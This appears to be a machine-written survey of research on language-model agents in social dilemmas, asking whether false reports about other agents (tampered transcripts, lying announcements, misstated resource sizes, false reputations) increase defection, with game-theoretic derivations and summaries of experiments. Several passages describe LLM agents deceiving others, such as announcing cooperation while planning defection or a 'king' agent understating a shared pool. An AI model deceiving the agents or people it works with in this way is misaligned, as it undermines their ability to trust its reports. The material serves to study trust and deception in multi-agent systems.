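# Do language-model agents defect more when reports about others are false? The evidence from social dilemmas and what it means for trust in multi-agent systems

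## The games, the agents and the kinds of false report

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly receives a text description of its situation and returns an action. When several agents share work or a resource, each learns what the others are doing mostly by reading text that can be wrong. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. In their experiments, Agent A chooses to cooperate. Before Agent B's turn, the simulation software changes A's entry in the shared transcript to say that A defected, and has the same language model write a one-sentence justification to match. Nothing in the transcript marks the edit, so Agent B must decide whether to cooperate with a partner that appears to have just defected.

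Researchers use social dilemmas to study whether agents in B's position defect more than they would have if they had read the truth. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. To defect is to choose the selfish or safe action over the one that benefits the group. A false report is any statement reaching an agent that differs from the facts, whatever the reason.

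### Four games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard payoffs. The table shows the points for the player choosing the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. This makes it the dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

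In a single round, no report about the partner gives a self-interested player a reason to change its choice. Reports matter when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can reciprocate the other's cooperation or defection. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a ten-round version and has models play against fixed rules such as Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. If Tit-for-Tat receives one false report of defection, it will defect in the next round even though its partner cooperated.

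The public goods game puts a larger group in the same bind. Each of N players starts with an endowment e, pays some amount c into a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and splits the result equally, regardless of who paid in. A player's payoff is

(e − c) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens a round and set the multiplier at 1.6. If all seven use one pool, a token paid in comes back to its owner as 1.6/7, or about 0.23 of a token, so keeping it always pays better. Yet seven full contributors end the round with 32 tokens each, against 20 if nobody contributes. One free-rider among six full contributors does best of all, with about 47. (The paper's own totals for universal cooperation and universal free-riding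 are 52 and 40, because they include a separate 20 tokens that agents can spend on rewarding or punishing each other.)

Users of a common-pool resource decide how much to take from a shared stock that regrows if they show restraint and collapses if they do not. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a fishing scenario in which a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If they take more than 50 tons in total, the stock begins to shrink, and if it falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

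Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, uses a similar pool of 120 units with four agents. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves behind, so it can gain by taking more at the others' expense. An agent that takes 3 more units gains 1 point from them but loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, a net gain of 0.25, while each of the other three loses 0.75. The pool does not shrink if the four agents together take no more than half of it, or one eighth each. That is 15 units each when the pool is full and 7.5 when it is down to 60, so an agent has to know the pool's current size to work out its sustainable share.

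Much of the evidence on false reports comes from the Stag Hunt, which, unlike the other three games, is a coordination game. Players choose between hunting stag, which succeeds only if enough of them join in, and hunting hare, which anyone can do alone. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four players earn 10 each if they all hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts stag gets 0 if anyone else hunts hare. In Liu and colleagues' version, a successful stag hunt earns 4, a failed one earns 0, and hunting hare always earns 2. They vary how many stag hunters are needed for success, for instance three out of five.

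If a player in the four-person Stag Hunt expects the other three to hunt stag, it can expect to earn 10 by joining them and 3 by defecting. If it expects even one of them to hunt hare, it can expect 0 from hunting stag and still 3 from defecting. Defecting is therefore the safe choice but not the dominant one, and how confident a player must be before stag is worth the risk depends on the payoffs. As long as success takes at least two hunters, all-stag and all-hare are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by switching alone.

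The Stag Hunt does not strictly meet the definition of a social dilemma given above, so *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs it as a coordination baseline, separate from its four social dilemmas. An agent that chooses hare after reading that two of its partners did so is responding sensibly to its information. Calling this choice defection is convenient, but the choice is not evidence of greed, and a finding from the Stag Hunt may not carry over to a game where defecting earns more even when the other players cooperate.

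### What an agent can know

Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, define agentic models as ones that reason, act and interact. In these games, models do all three through text. El Mir and colleagues publish their full prompts. In each round, the software first sends the model the rules and the history of play, and the model replies with one word to broadcast to the group. A second prompt repeats the rules and history, adds the words that all players broadcast, and instructs the model to reason step by step before naming its action. The model must reply in JSON, a structured format, so that a program can extract the choice. If the reply is malformed, the software prompts the model once more, and if the second reply is also malformed, the researchers exclude the round from their statistics.

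The software takes each move only from the action field, not from the reasoning. In 29 of 12,600 replies from honest agents, the choice in the reasoning differed from the one in the action field.

Playing a game does not change the model's parameters, so an agent remembers earlier rounds only through text that the software puts back into its prompt. Experimenters differ in how much they put back. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) supplies the payoff matrix and the last ten rounds, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues supply five rounds, and Liu and colleagues keep the whole transcript. A false line would drop out of the prompt after ten rounds in the first set-up and stay to the end in the last. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes how the record of a single defensive move can persist in a long history for many rounds, and a false record of such a move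 would persist just as well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also reshuffle the agents' identifiers every round, so an agent could not learn to distrust one particular player even if it had grounds to.

An agent of this kind therefore knows about events only through the reports in its prompt. Unlike a fisher, who can row out and look at the lake, it can discover that a report about the lake is false only by noticing that other text contradicts it. Payoffs sometimes contradict a report. A cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma that reads "your partner defected" but also reads that it earned 3 points can work out that one of the two statements is false, since a betrayed cooperator earns 0. Liu and colleagues' design removes that check, because their software calculates the payoffs from the edited actions. El Mir and colleagues give agents the messages, actions and payoffs of every earlier round,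 so an agent can compare a broken promise with the move that broke it.

### How falsehood gets in

Four kinds of statement can carry a falsehood to an agent.

| Channel | What the agent reads | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Action report | "Player 2 defected in round 4." | Player 2 cooperated. |
| Announcement | "I will hunt stag this round." | The sender hunts hare. |
| State report | "The lake holds 60 tons of fish." | It holds 100. |
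| Reputation record | "This player defected in its last three games." | It cooperated in all three. |

An action report, such as the edited transcript that Agent B received, states what a player did in an earlier turn or round. In most experiments, the software writes these reports and they are accurate. In Piatti and colleagues' lake game, for example, agents submit their catches privately and the software then publishes each one.

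An announcement is a non-binding statement of what a player is about to do. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them has no direct effect on payoffs. A player may mean an announcement and still not act on it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intended deception from a later change of course by having each agent write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then choose an action after seeing everyone's announcements. If the announcement contradicts the plan and the agent then breaks the announcement as planned, the agent intended the deception. If the plan and announcement agree and only the action departs from them, the agent changed course at the last step. The plan is text generated by a model, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not reflect the computation behind the action.

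A state report describes the shared environment. In one version of Borah's game, a "king" sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure to three "peasants", who see only that figure when they decide how much to take. The king then takes as much as it likes from what is left. A low figure may persuade the peasants to leave more for the king.

A reputation record describes a player's past conduct, using information from third parties or a central log. It matters most when players are strangers. Tewolde and colleagues give players a new partner every round and show them that partner's recent games. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had played in their own recent games. Outside the laboratory, such information can spread through gossip or public reviews. A player can check an action report about its own game against its own payoff, but it can't check a reputation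 record in this way because it didn't play in the games described.

On any of these channels, the falsehood may come from error, tampering or lying. An error is unintentional, as when a logging fault records the wrong move or an agent summarising earlier rounds hallucinates, meaning that it produces a plausible but untrue statement. Tampering means that someone or something alters a report between its origin and its reader, as Liu and colleagues' software does. They call the affected players "corrupted" rather than "adversarial" because the model behind each of them intended no harm. A lie is a false report whose sender has the information to know it is false, so an agent that sincerely announces stag and then changes its mind has sent a false report without lying. El Mir and colleagues' deceiver is a simple script, not a language model, that always broadcasts "stag" and always hunts hare.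 Their experiment therefore concerns the victims of a lie and cannot show when a model would tell one.

The report an agent receives may be worded identically in all three cases, but the pattern over time can differ. Liu and colleagues' software inverts the same players' actions in every round, whereas a logging fault might affect any player just once.

In some of Willis and colleagues' matches, the software has a 10% chance of swapping each player's chosen move for the other one. This noise in the actions differs from false reporting because the partner learns correctly which move took effect, although it may misjudge what the player intended.

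### The comparison that would settle it

To test whether false reports cause defection, an experimenter must put the same agents in the same game under two conditions, one with true reports and one with false ones, and count the misinformed agents' choices. Without the true-report condition, the experimenter can't tell how many of them would have defected anyway.

Counting choices instead of outcomes matters because an outcome can fail even when no agent changes its behaviour. Liu and colleagues' five-player Stag Hunt needs three stag hunters to succeed. If all five agents choose stag but the software inverts three of those choices, the record shows only two stag hunters and the hunt fails, although every agent cooperated. The count also has to exclude the liar's own moves. In El Mir and colleagues' game, a stag hunt needs all four players, so a scripted defector makes it fail whatever the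 other three do.

Liu and colleagues keep each agent's original choice separate from the public version, which makes the right count possible. But their edit changes both the transcript and the action that determines the payoffs. When Agent B reads that A hunted hare, that isn't what A chose, but it is what will count towards the hunt, so B has good reason to be cautious. They acknowledge that isolating the effect of misleading communication would require falsifying the transcript while carrying out the original choices, and they leave that to future work. Their main five-player setting also has no condition without edits.

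Even in a better-designed experiment, a model that receives the line "Player 2 defected" cannot respond to the line's falsity unless something else in the prompt contradicts it. An undetected false report of defection should therefore do as much damage as a true one. Experiments in which every report is accurate are also relevant evidence, because they show how agents react to reading about defection.

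The direction of each falsehood also has to be recorded, because an average over all false reports could hide two opposite effects. Liu and colleagues' inversion can turn a choice of hare into a public "stag" or a choice of stag into a public "hare". A false "stag" encourages cooperation in the round in which it arrives, and any extra defection comes later, once the others have seen what the liar did.

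With state reports, even "defection" is hard to define. Suppose that Borah's pool holds 60 units and the king announces 120. If three peasants take 15 units each, each takes one eighth of the announced stock, but twice what the real stock can bear. All three have over-extracted from the true pool, even though they showed restraint given the only figure they had.

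## What game theory predicts when reports can be false

Defection is the dominant action in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player that cares only about its own points should defect whatever it reads about its partner. If it believes its partner will cooperate with probability q, it should expect to earn 1 + q more points by defecting than by cooperating. A report can change the size of this advantage by changing q, but it can't make cooperating the better choice.

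If an agent changes its choice in a one-round game after reading about its partner, it isn't maximising its own payoff. It may be giving weight to fairness, or it may have learned responses in training that suit repeated games. The payoffs alone aren't enough to predict whether such an agent will cooperate or defect.

For a payoff maximiser, false reports start to matter in repeated games and in coordination games. Repetition supports cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in the last round because doing so can't reduce their later payoffs. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Theorists therefore usually assume a fixed probability, δ, that each round is followed by another.

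### Permanent retaliation and false alarms

The harshest way to enforce cooperation is to cooperate until the partner defects and then to defect for ever. Write T for the 5 points from defecting against a cooperator, R for the 3 from mutual cooperation and P for the 1 from mutual defection. Against a partner that follows this rule, cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

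δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

Now let the reports be fallible in one direction. Real defections always appear in the record, but in each round of mutual cooperation there is also a probability φ that the record shows a defection that never happened. Both players see this false alarm, and both defect from then on. It is easiest to count points above the 1 per round that mutual defection pays. Cooperation brings 2 extra points in the current round and survives into the next round with probability δ(1 − φ), so in total it is worth 2/(1 − δ(1 − φ)) extra points. Cheating brings 4 extra points once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays if

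δ(1 − φ) ≥ 0.5

This condition is surprisingly easy to meet. Players still have reason to cooperate at false alarm rates of up to 44% when δ is 0.9, and up to about 17% when δ is 0.6.

Defection rises long before the limit, though. With δ at 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and without false alarms the players cooperate in all of them. With a 10% false alarm rate, they cooperate in only 5.3 rounds on average and spend the rest punishing each other, although neither had a reason to cheat. An experimenter who counts defections would find a large effect of false reports even though the incentive to cooperate is intact.

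The derivation depends on both players seeing the alarm, as they would in a shared transcript. If only one sees it, that player starts defecting against a partner that doesn't know why. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) studies this case, using quarrelling states as its example, and distinguishes two errors that earlier theorists often treated as one. In an implementation error, a player means to cooperate but defects by mistake, and both players know what happened. The swapped moves in Willis and colleagues' matches, which occur with 10% probability, are errors of this type. In a divergent perception, a player cooperates but its partner sees a defection. A false action report that only one player believes is a divergent perception, and a remedy for implementation errors may not fix it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) points to models that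 extend the problem to reputations, where observers judge privately and sometimes wrongly.

### Tit-for-tat when players misread each other

Tit-for-tat looks far more forgiving than the extreme rule of permanent retaliation, since it punishes one defection with one defection. It matters here partly because the cooperative and neutral strategies that Willis and colleagues had language models write broadly follow it.

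Let two tit-for-tat players each misread the other's last move with probability ε, independently and in both directions. If a player's partner cooperated with probability p in one round, the player cooperates in the next with probability p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. Starting from full cooperation, the cooperation rate in round n is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ⁻¹

For any ε between 0 and 1 this tends to one half. A lower error rate slows the decline but doesn't change the limit. The two players' moves also become independent, so in the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same average for tit-for-tat with errors. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that tit-for-tat's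 performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

How much of this an experiment can detect depends on the length of the game. In round ten, the players still cooperate 92% of the time at a 1% error rate, but only 57% of the time at a 10% error rate.

The 50% floor also depends on errors running in both directions. One false report of defection starts a feud in which the players take turns defecting, for an average of 2.5 points each. The feud ends if a player then misreads a defection as cooperation, but it becomes mutual defection if a player misreads another cooperation as defection. These two errors are equally likely when errors run both ways. When every error is a false alarm, only the second can happen, and tit-for-tat players cannot return to cooperation once both defect. Their cooperation rate in round n is (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 39% by round ten when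 the false alarm rate φ is 10%, and eventually to zero.

### Generosity and contrition

Molander's remedy is unconditional generosity, which means sometimes cooperating even after a defection. In the version Boerlijst and colleagues describe, a player always returns cooperation but retaliates against only two thirds of defections. If two such players misread one move in ten, in the long run they cooperate 86% of the time and average 2.84 points, compared with 50% and 2.25 points for strict tit-for-tat.

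A partner that forgives too often can be exploited. Suppose a player deliberately defects once and then returns to cooperating, against a partner that forgives a share g of defections. The player gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − g. If later rounds count as much as the present one, the player gains nothing on average as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so the partner can forgive at most a third of defections without rewarding deliberate ones.

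As false reports become more common, players need to forgive more to keep cooperating, but they can forgive less without being exploited. This is because a partner that often misreads moves responds less to what a player really did. At a 10% error rate, a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 2.97 points a round against a partner that forgives a third of reported defections, while steady cooperation earns 2.80. The partner has to cut its forgiveness to a fifth to remove the advantage of alternating, and two players that forgive only a fifth cooperate in 78% of rounds instead of 86%.

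The other classic repair is contrition, used by contrite tit-for-tat, which keeps track of each player's standing. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected while it was in good standing and its partner was not. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner isn't. A player that defects by accident therefore loses its standing and accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, after which both players are in good standing again. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the two repairs. Generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition did even better once the others had adapted.

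But Wu and Axelrod studied noise in which players sometimes make a different move from the one they intended. Contrition works only if both players agree on who was at fault, and a false report that only one player sees prevents that agreement. The table shows how four rules respond to a single false report. In round 2 both players cooperate (C), but the first player reads that the second defected (D). Each pair of letters gives the true moves, with the misinformed player's move first.

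| Rule that both players follow | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC |
| Pavlov | CC | DC | DD | CC |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | CC | DC | CD | CC |

The contrite players feud exactly as the plain tit-for-tat players do, because each believes its own defections were justified and the other's were not. Boerlijst et al. and Herrera and Kydd both show this failure round by round.

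Contrition could still work if the false report is public and the accused player accepts it. That acceptance is more plausible from a language-model agent than from a person. If the agent's only record of its last choice is a shared log that falsely lists a defection, it has good reason to make amends.

Pavlov, the third rule in the table, cooperates if and only if the two players made the same move in the last round. It doesn't require the players to agree on who was to blame, and a single false report disrupts only two rounds. Its weakness is that it cooperates every second round with a player that always defects. The defector then averages 3 points a round, as much as it would from mutual cooperation. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov is not robust.

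Herrera and Kydd designed the last rule for divergent perceptions. A player following it retaliates when its partner has just exploited it or appears to have defected twice in a row. The exceptions are that it returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, or if it exploited its partner in the round before its partner exploited it. In a tournament with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1 and a 10% rate of both kinds of error, players using this rule averaged 3.89 points against each other. Contrite players averaged 2.17, barely more than the 2 for constant mutual defection. Generous tit-for-tat averaged only 2.52, but Herrera and Kydd's version forgives just 5% of defections. They also note that their payoffs favour rules that return to cooperation. Against unconditional defectors, their own rule scored only 1.67.

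### How sure a stag hunter has to be

In the Stag Hunt a report can change the best choice even in a single round. Liu and colleagues work out how confident a player must be. Let q be the chance that each other player hunts stag, and treat the players' choices as independent. With five players, three hunters needed, 4 points for a successful hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for hare, a player should hunt stag if the chance of success is at least one half. It succeeds if at least two of the other four join in, which gives

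1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³ ≥ 0.5

and this holds when q is above about 0.39. The same payoffs give very different thresholds when the number of hunters needed changes.

| Hunters needed, out of five | Lowest q at which stag pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.84 |

In El Mir and colleagues' game, hunting stag earns 10 only if all four players do it, and hunting hare earns 3. If each of the other three players independently hunts stag with probability q, a player should hunt stag when 10q³ ≥ 3, which means q must be at least about 0.67. Liu and colleagues found that models' choices often agree with a cutoff of this kind.

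A false report of defection does less damage when a group can succeed without every member. In the unanimity game, a single "hare" report rules out stag if the reader believes it completely. In the three-of-five game, the same report leaves the reader needing two hunters from the remaining three players, and its threshold for each of them rises from 0.39 to 0.5. An agent that gives each of them a 0.45 chance of hunting stag would switch to hare, while one that gives them a 0.6 chance would keep hunting stag. A second "hare" report raises the threshold to 0.71, so both agents would switch.

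Independence is a strong assumption when all players run on the same model, as they do in Liu and colleagues' groups. If the others always make the same choice as one another, the chance of success is q. The threshold then drops from 0.67 to 0.3 in the unanimity game and rises from 0.39 to 0.5 in the three-of-five game. Players also move in turn, so a player late in the order has already read several of the others' public moves and has less to guess. Liu and colleagues describe their formula as an approximation for these reasons, and say it is not evidence that a model makes such a calculation.

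### Correcting for reports that flip

A reader that knows how often reports are wrong can allow for it. Suppose that each report has a known probability ε of flipping, from "stag" to "hare" or the reverse. The share of "stag" reports, r, then comes from true stags reported correctly and true hares reported wrongly:

r = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε

Solving for the true share gives

q = (r − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Suppose 62% of reports in the unanimity game are "stag" and the flip rate is 20%. A naive reader takes 0.62 as its estimate and hunts hare, because the threshold for stag is 0.67. A reader that corrects for the flips calculates 0.42/0.6 = 0.70 and hunts stag, which is worth 3.43 points at that rate, against 3 for hare. The naive reader therefore defects because of false reports, even though it had enough information to correct for them.

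Correcting for false reports raises a reader's estimate if it starts above one half and lowers it if it starts below, so correction can make the reader less trusting. If 40% of the reports are "stag" in the three-of-five game, the naive reader's estimate is just above the threshold of 0.39, and the reader hunts stag. The corrected estimate is 0.33, which makes hare the better choice.

The formula works only if there are enough reports for r to be a stable share and ε is right. In the unanimity game, a reader that assumes a 20% flip rate when all the reports are true would adjust the reported share from 0.62 to 0.70, hunt stag and earn 2.38 points on average instead of 3. At a flip rate of 50%, the reports carry no information and the formula can't be used. Liu and colleagues don't tell their agents how many players are corrupted, and the rules they compare with the agents' choices don't correct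 for false reports.

In their game, the uncorrected share is the right one to use, because the software flips the action along with the report. If the flips in the example above also changed the moves, the naive reader would be right to hunt hare. A reader therefore needs to know how falsehoods arise as well as how often they occur.

### False bad news and false good news

A false report of defection pushes players toward defecting in all these games. It triggers retaliation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and lowers the estimate of the others' cooperation in the Stag Hunt. It can also lead to real defections. If four stag hunters each estimate the others' cooperation at 0.70 and false reports lower that to 0.60, all four hunt hare, and the next round's history contains four real defections. Correcting the original reports would not then remove this new evidence.

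False good news can have the opposite effect. The same four players, starting with an estimate of 0.60, would all hunt stag if false reports raised it to 0.70, and each would earn 10 instead of 3. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection that a tit-for-tat player misreads as cooperation can end a cycle of retaliation. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found in simulations that one-directional noise turning defection into cooperation helped forgiving strategies escape permanent defection but also exposed them to exploitation.

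Suppose players respond to a recorded defection by defecting permanently. There are no false alarms, but a share μ of real defections is recorded as cooperation. A defector may then escape punishment, so the continuation probability δ needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 1/(2 − μ). If half of all defections are recorded as cooperation, δ must be at least 0.67. False reports of cooperation therefore do not change an honest cooperator's behaviour at first, but they weaken everyone else's incentive to cooperate rather than exploit others.

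Whether a lie benefits the liar depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose false promise persuades its partner to cooperate earns 5 points by defecting, instead of the 1 point it would have earned if its partner had defected. In El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, a player that announces stag and hunts hare gets 3 points, the same as if it had announced hare. Players who believe the announcement get 0 points instead of 3, so the lie harms them without benefiting the liar.

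## How language models play when reports are true

Unlike the rules in the derivations above, which cooperate or retaliate in a fixed way, language models vary in how often they defect when everything they read is true. Their defection rate ranges from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the model, the game and even the layout of the prompt.

### Contributions to a public good

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their public goods game between January and March 2025, so their results describe older models. Over 15 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model from Meta, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than half as much on average: 5.4 tokens for o1-mini, 9.2 for o1-preview and 9.3 for o3-mini at its low reasoning setting.

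The paper's data do not show that more reasoning means less cooperation, although it presents this result as a failure of reasoning models. o3-mini's contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 11.1 tokens at its medium setting to 12.6 at its high setting, though the high setting had only one run. The agents also chose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama's agents nearly always joined, while o1-mini's joined only 28% of the time, which may account for part of the gap.

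*The Memory Curse* reports results for newer reasoning models in a three-player public goods game without sanctions. With five rounds of history in the prompt, as in the 2025 study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B contributed 29% and 50% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B always contributed. The researchers told every model to reason step by step, so written reasoning alone can't explain the difference. But GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see at least one earlier round. The 2025 finding therefore holds for some reasoning models in public goods games, but not for reasoning models in general.

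### Longer true histories

*The Memory Curse* mainly varied how many earlier rounds an agent could read, from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The study tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and ran each setting three times.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the experiments included the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money and the lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense, so each has a reason to undercut the other. In the Trust Game, a player who trusts the other gains only if the other honours that trust. The table gives selected cooperation rates, in per cent, by number of visible rounds.

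| Model and game | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 5 | 98 | 90 | 98 |

With no history, most models usually defect, much as Tewolde and colleagues found for recent models in single-shot dilemmas. One or two rounds of history usually raise cooperation sharply, but more history then lowers it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by the paper's count. Even within the Trust Game, the fall between 2 and 80 rounds ranges from 85 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 3 points for the small model Mistral-7B.

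These declines happen without any false reports, because a long history keeps old defections in the prompt. To test whether the content of the history mattered and not just its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but recovered less when they kept more of the real rounds. The invented records were false reports of actions, and they made agents cooperate more.

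The researchers also paired agents that could see 2 rounds of history with agents that could see 80. In the Trust Game, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the shorter history had a cooperation rate 28 points higher than its partner's. Both agents played the same game, so the difference came from how much of the record each could see.

*The Memory Curse* attributes the decline partly to explicit reasoning. With 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it answered directly. But the paper highlights the game with the largest gap for each model, and its payoff tables include cases where a model earned more with reasoning. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B earned 1.26 points a round with reasoning and 1.00, the payoff when nobody contributes, without it.

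The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all. As the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, words about trust and cooperation became 57% rarer in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common across the models. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, which was not in the training data. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

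An experiment that adds a false defection to a two-round history therefore starts from a very different baseline than one that adds it to an 80-round history. Where cooperation has already fallen to 4%, a false report can lower it by at most four percentage points.

### After one real defection

A model's response to a single real defection is a good guide to how much damage a false report of one could do. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Reordering or relabelling the options made little difference.

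The researchers told GPT-4 that the game would last ten rounds, which makes permanent defection the equilibrium strategy for a selfish player. GPT-4 also defected in every round when they told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, so the defection wasn't merely a failure to detect that the partner had become cooperative. It did start cooperating again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 is an old model, and a warning about mistaken moves isn't the same as a warning about mistaken reports, but the result suggests that a single sentence about error can limit the damage from a recorded defection.

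More recent models also retaliate, but most stop sooner. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) described each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. When told that they had cooperated and their partner had defected, four of the five models defected in all 50 trials, while Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 13.

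The models differed more in what they did after defecting against a cooperator. A model is in this position when it has retaliated and its partner has returned to cooperation. The last column of the table shows how long retaliation would last on average if the partner cooperated from then on and the model based each choice only on the previous round.

| Model | Cooperates after defecting against a cooperator | Rounds of retaliation, once begun |
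|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | never ends |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 50 | about 50 |
| GPT-5 | 27 of 50 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49 of 50 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 of 50 | 1 |

The figure for Gemini is rough because it depends on one cooperative answer in 50. A short retaliation may also not restore cooperation if the partner retaliates too. For example, if two players both follow Claude Sonnet 4's rule, a single defection makes them take turns defecting indefinitely, as two tit-for-tat players would.

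These answers came from isolated questions, and the models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. When Pal and colleagues had the same models play each other for at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated throughout, so no model had anything to retaliate against. When the researchers announced that there would be exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Live games like these are good for testing false reports because the rate of defection is normally close to zero, so an invented defection would be the first that either player had seen.

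### What a model believes about its opponent

In theory, a report changes an agent's choice by changing what it believes about the other player. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* follows that process sentence by sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model. The model played 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, of 30 rounds each, against five fixed opponents. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which strategy the opponent was following and one about what it would do itself. They recorded the probability it gave each answer.

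Against an opponent that always cooperated, the average probability the model gave to the correct answer about its opponent rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten and 1.00 in the last ten. Its probability of defecting also rose, from 0.60 to 0.92 and then 0.98. Within a single round, the model's belief about the opponent usually settled about 40% of the way through its reasoning, while its choice to defect settled only near the end. In one round the researchers examined closely, the model went from being confident about the opponent to deciding to defect in as few as five more sentences.

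This is sound play, since a player loses nothing by defecting against someone who will cooperate regardless. GPT-4 behaved the same way when it knew that its partner would defect only once. Good reports about a partner may therefore not always protect cooperation, because a record of unbroken cooperation, true or false, could convince a model of this kind that it can safely exploit its partner. In a Stag Hunt, believing that the partner will cooperate would favour cooperation.

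An agent can become unduly suspicious even when the reports it receives are true. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, where cooperating is the best reply, the probability the model assigned to the correct opponent fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its defection rate rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Its own defections had provoked defections in return, and it increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects. In 95% of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, the right answer had appeared earlier in its reasoning.

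The evidence that belief drives the choice is based on timing and correlation, because the researchers didn't change the belief and observe the effect. All of it comes from one model playing against opponents that never adapted.

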